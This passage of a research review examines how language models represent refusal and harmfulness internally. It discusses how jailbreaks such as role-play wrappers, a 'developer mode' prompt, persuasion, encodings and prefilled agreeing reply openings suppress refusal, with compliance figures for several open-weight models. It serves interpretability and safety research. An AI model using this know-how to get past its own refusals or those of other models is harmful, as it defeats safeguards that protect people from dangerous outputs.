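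Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that a whole family of directions can control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 types of refusal. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were similar to one another, while those for refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague were further away. Yet steering a model along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between more refusals of harmful requests and more needless refusals. The paper proposes that a shared core of internal features produces refusal, while other features shape its style.

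The difference in averages between harmful and harmless requests could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture, because models refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares averages over refused and non-refused prompts, but this helps only if some refused prompts are harmless or some non-refused prompts are harmful.

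### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined cases where models had wrongly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. They compared the vectors at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers.

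When models answered harmful requests, their internal states at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests that models answer. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. Models therefore seem to detect harm at the request and form their tendency to refuse slightly later. In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers report that models refused far less when the prompt lacked the template's closing tokens, which fits this account.

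A causal test added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model could answer only "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the model's internal activity for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The first half of their test is convincing, but the second is weaker because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so steering towards refusal could make it more likely whatever the model had judged. When a reader of the post asked what "refusal" meant here, the researchers replied that the direction may elicit refusal words without making the model decline in any deeper sense. The test shows that the two directions have different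 effects, but it would be better evidence about the model's judgement if the answer meaning "harmless" were a word that never appears in refusals.

In the jailbreaks Zhao and colleagues tested, the model's internal refusal signal was generally low, but its harm signal stayed high for some of them. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Persuasion therefore had not removed the harm signal in most of these cases.

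In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied five models and seven attack strategies and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Jailbreaks moved the models' activity towards the region of safe prompts, which the researchers interpret as a distorted perception of harm. But they trained their probes on ordinary safe and harmful prompts, so the probes have the same problem as the 2024 direction. A fall in a probe's score could mean that the model no longer represents the prompt as harmful, or only that it no longer tends to refuse.

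Both conclusions could be right for different attacks. *HARC* (2026), which describes a training method that ties the harm and refusal signals together, reports that jailbreaks suppress one or the other before the model writes its first token. In its plot of one signal against the other, different classes of attack occupy separate regions. This would help explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes did so poorly on unseen methods, because a probe that has learned to detect a missing harm signal will miss an attack that leaves that signal intact.

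### What role-play changes inside the model

Role-play is a good test case, because the harmful request stays in the prompt word for word. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. The difference between the average vectors for the harmful and harmless versions is the harmful–benign contrast. They measured it once for the plain requests, giving a reference $r$, and again with both versions inside the role-play wrapper, giving $\delta$. The projection score compares the two:

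$$\rho(\delta\mid r)=\frac{\langle\delta,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2+\varepsilon},\qquad\varepsilon=10^{-8}.$$

The tiny $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Without it, the score equals

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two contrasts. A score near 1 means that the contrast is about as strong in its original direction as it was without role-play. The score can fall because the contrast shrinks, because it turns in another direction, or both. If $r=(4,0)$ and $\delta=(1,2)$, for example, the contrast has kept 56% of its length, but the score is only $4/16=0.25$.

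Chowdhury and colleagues then separated the requests that the model stopped refusing under role-play from those it still refused. The scores below are for AdvBench requests and come from the last quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Position | Effect of role-play on refusal | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Reversed | 0.75–0.80 |
| Assistant start | Reversed | 0.09–0.14 |
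| Assistant start | Refusal held | 0.26–0.30 |

When role-play worked, most of the contrast remained at the request, but little remained at the assistant-start position, where the reply begins. In Gemma, the contrast kept about 95% of its length at the request and about 25% at the assistant-start position, where its direction also changed. The missing system message can't explain this result in Gemma, because Gemma never had a system message.

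The comparison with retained refusals is less reliable. Even when the model still refused, more than two-thirds of the signal was gone, so a large loss isn't enough to reverse a refusal. The model also still refused few requests under role-play. For Llama, the retained group had four requests in the academic wrapper and five in the military one, compared with more than 450 reversals in each. An average difference between four harmful and four harmless requests will be noisy.

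Unlike the other position, the assistant-start position also comes after the wrapper's closing instructions, which might weaken any difference between two requests, whether or not that difference concerns harm. Repeating the measurement with pairs of requests that differ only in a neutral way, such as one about cooking and one about gardening, would show how much of the loss is specific to harm.

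#### Restoring the lost signal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weakened contrast affects refusal by adding the missing part, $r-\delta$, to the vectors at the assistant-start position while leaving the prompt unchanged. In selected settings, models then refused 100% of the requests for which role-play had reversed refusal. When the researchers instead removed the contrast from plain requests, non-refusal rates were as high as 96.8%.

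These figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the direction was tested on the same requests used to derive it. The results show that activity at this position can control refusal, but they don't measure how well a fixed edit would work on new requests.

A second set of edits handled that problem better. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the average change that one piece of the wrapper caused in one group of requests, then reversed that change in another. The table shows the change in harmful compliance in percentage points. The last two columns are for prompts that also contained the persona.

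| Model | Scenario reversed | Instructions reversed | Scenario reversed, with persona | Instructions reversed, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | −29.4 | −14.1 | +1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | −33.1 | −68.1 | −10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | −10.9 | −10.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | −35.0 | +0.4 | +2.6 |

Without the persona, both edits reduced harmful compliance in all four models. Adding the persona made most of these effects much smaller. Similarly, in the behavioural results, each piece's contribution depended on which others were present.

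Reversing the scenario also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. This edit therefore works partly by making the models more likely to refuse in general, so it is a poor safeguard as it stands.

However, the 87.4 points don't measure how many good answers Gemma lost. Before the edit, about 82% of its replies to harmless requests in the military wrapper were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% gave useful help. After the edit, it refused practically all of these requests, but 43% to 45% of its replies contained useful help, because a refusal can include a safe alternative. Many of the harmless prompts were evidently a poor baseline for ordinary use.

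#### Which parts of the model matter

Chowdhury and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the parts that produce these effects. An attention module has several heads, each of which gathers information from other positions in its own way. In a run with the scenario, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with those from a run without it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have this effect. For the closing instructions, the most influential part was a feed-forward network in an earlier layer, where the same kind of replacement lowered compliance by 33.3 points.

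Earlier analyses had already used 230 of the 258 pairs in this final test. The effects were smaller in the other direction. Adding the heads' outputs from a prompt with a scenario to a prompt without one raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads account for part of the scenario's effect.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the feed-forward network affects refusal through a group of heads in a later layer. If it did, holding those heads at their original outputs should have blocked the network's effect, but doing so made no difference. Replacing both parts together lowered compliance by 53.1 points, compared with 40.6 for the network alone and 34.4 for the heads alone. The researchers call the result "combined influence, not a pathway". Both parts influence refusal, but the route between them is unknown.

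They also tested whether the scenario heads distinguish acting something out from analysing it. Moving the heads' outputs between prompts with those two instructions changed compliance by 44 to 59 points. Moving them between different wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed compliance to some extent, so the heads may respond to the wording rather than the meaning.

A persona could instead work by making the model adopt a different character. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to have a malicious character. They found that prompts suited to that character were more effective jailbreaks on these models, and that the prompts and the character involved overlapping internal activity. Because the character came from fine-tuning, the result doesn't show that role-play activates anything similar in an ordinary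 chat model.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between attacks. Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA, a method that searches for the smallest set of internal changes needed to make a model refuse a specific, previously successful jailbreak prompt.

LOCA starts with a pair of prompts, a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that gets it answered. It describes the vectors at each position using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity into a large set of directions, many of which people can interpret as concepts. It then copies the strength of one concept at one token from the refused prompt into the jailbreak, and repeats this until the model's first token matches the start of the original refusal.

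Trying every possible change would take too long, so the method estimates their effects. Let $p_o$ and $p_j$ be the first-token probabilities for the original prompt and the jailbreak, and let $\mathrm{KL}$ be a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For token $i$ and concept direction $v$, the estimated change in that gap is

$$d(i,v)=\left\langle\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j),\,v\right\rangle\;\left\langle h_{o,i}-h_{j,i},\,v\right\rangle.$$

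The first factor is how quickly the gap changes as the jailbreak's vector moves along the concept, and the second is how far the vector has to move. LOCA makes the change with the most negative value and then recalculates the values, because one change can alter the effects of the others.

Llama-3.1-8B returned to refusing after about six changes on average, and Gemma 3 27B after about nine in its later layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes, so not every edit of this size restores refusal.

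In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message. By the middle layers, it mostly changed punctuation within the message and the template tokens after it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the tendency to refuse forms after the request, but it also shows that punctuation inside the message can carry some of the refusal signal.

In one example, a jailbreak told Llama that it was in a special mode for software developers. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests at the template token that introduces the assistant, and the other weakened a concept associated with harmless programming questions at a punctuation mark. This suggests that the jailbreak had both weakened a signal of harm and made the request look like ordinary coding work, a combination that no single direction would capture.

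The explanation was less clear in an early layer, where it took five changes to cause a refusal. The last change strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which one would expect to make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that concept.

A small set of changes that restores refusal also may not explain why the jailbreak worked. A strong enough warning might make the model refuse regardless of what the attack had changed. LOCA chooses changes one at a time, so it may miss a smaller set. Matching the first token also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is a refusal. LOCA still provides the most direct evidence that different jailbreaks can have different internal explanations, since most other methods assume a common one.

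### Replies with a supplied opening

Some software lets a person write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. If those words express agreement, many models go on to comply. This method leaves the prompt unchanged, whereas Wei and colleagues (2023) used the prompt to tell models how to begin. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) used such openings to study how a refusal fails after the model has read the whole request.

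Kwon trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from the vector at the last prompt token. It scores requests from 0 to 1.

| Model | Refusal of plain requests | Refusal with supplied opening | Average harm score when the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |
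| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

The opening couldn't have lowered the harm scores, because the model calculates the vector at the last prompt token, before it reaches the opening. The experiment shows that the harm signal was already strong and that a strong signal wasn't enough to keep the model refusing. With a weaker opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 requests, and higher harm scores were only moderately associated with refusal (an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72).

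By Zhao and colleagues' account, a probe at this position might be detecting the model's tendency to refuse rather than the prompt's harmfulness. One of Kwon's controls suggests otherwise. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, yet the probe gave the set an average score of only 0.23. However, like the probes for jailbreak success, this probe generalises poorly. It gave harmful prompts from a different source an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.97 for prompts like those in its training data.

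#### How early the reply is decided

Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety training is shallow because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply. Supplying those tokens should then be enough to defeat it, as Kwon's table shows. Kwon also tested which part of the reply matters by adding the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at different positions. Adding it over the supplied opening and about the first seven tokens after it brought refusal back to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole reply (41%). Adding it over the second half of the reply gave only 6%, even at twice the strength, and adding it at a single position at the start gave 9%. The decision to refuse seems to depend on a short stretch at the beginning of the reply rather than on one token.

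Kwon's controls show that refusal can return for reasons unrelated to harm. Replacing the whole vector at the start of the reply with one from harmful requests restored refusal to 100%, but so did using one from harmless requests. Any large disturbance at that position disrupted the continuation and caused the model to refuse. Adding only the harm direction passed a stricter test, producing 48% refusal compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size, although some random directions reached 60%.

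Transferring the average difference between a refusing and a complying run worked better. It restored refusal to 74% on new requests, while random changes of the same size restored none. Refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The single harm direction was much less selective when Kwon added it at every position, including the prompt. Refusal of harmful requests rose to 58%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones.

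#### Why the opening has such a strong effect

The opening may switch off a safety mechanism, or the model may just continue the text in front of it, as it learned to do in pretraining. To test this, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusal was 1%.

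Kwon then repeated the edit on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control edit left it at 64%. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. Since models without a safety mechanism depend on the opening in the same way, most of the effect comes from ordinary text continuation.

Safety training seems to determine what the model does when the opening has less influence on it. The edit made continued compliance less likely, and 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. Refusal is therefore something like the chat model's fallback, but it isn't equally strong in every chat model. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the edit reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusal.

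#### Role-play compared with encoding

Kwon also ran the harm probe on other kinds of jailbreak. It still found harm represented in the model when requests used role-play or a changed tense, but not when they used heavy encodings such as Base64 or Morse code. This result is exploratory, and the paper gives it only one sentence. Kwon had predicted that the probe would miss fewer encoded requests in larger models, but a test at three model sizes refuted this, and the results for individual techniques couldn't be compared between models.

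The role-play result seems to conflict with Chowdhury and colleagues, who found that little of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained at the assistant-start position. But the two measurements differ. A probe can separate the two groups of prompts even when the gap between them is small, as long as the prompts within each group vary even less. The projection score measures the size of the gap. A signal could therefore remain detectable but be too weak to produce a refusal. Testing this would require both measurements on the same prompts and models.

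### How the results bear on the two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, without access to the models' internals. If objectives compete, a model should still represent the request as harmful, but pressures to answer should outweigh its tendency to refuse. The strong contrast at the request under role-play and the harm signal that persisted through many persuasion attempts both fit this prediction. Kwon's test on base models is more specific because it isolates one of the pressures Wei and colleagues named, the tendency to continue text the way it began.

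If mismatched generalisation keeps a model from registering harm, the harm signal should be weak at the request, but under role-play it isn't. If the model registers the harm but hasn't learned to refuse requests in that form, the harm signal should be strong and the refusal signal weak. A conflict between objectives would produce the same pattern, so it can't be distinguished from this gap in learning using the measurements made so far.

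The encoding result is little help here, because Kwon describes the encodings that erased the harm signal as ones the models couldn't decode. The grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues studied are a better test, since models can read them easily. Harm remained about equally detectable across those forms, even as refusal varied.

A training experiment could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same safety examples, placing some of one copy's examples inside role-play wrappers, and test both on wrappers neither had seen. If a modest number of examples restored the contrast at the assistant-start position without making the model refuse harmless role-play, a gap in training would be the better explanation. If refusal returned only when the model also became worse at following ordinary role-play instructions, that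 would suggest a conflict between objectives.

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The largest were a 72-billion-parameter model in the 2024 work on the refusal direction, a 70-billion-parameter Llama in an extra test by Chowdhury and colleagues, and Gemma 3 27B in Kumar and Ahuja's study. All are open-weight models much less capable than the current leading models, and Kwon's results began to change between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run the same tests on their own leading models.
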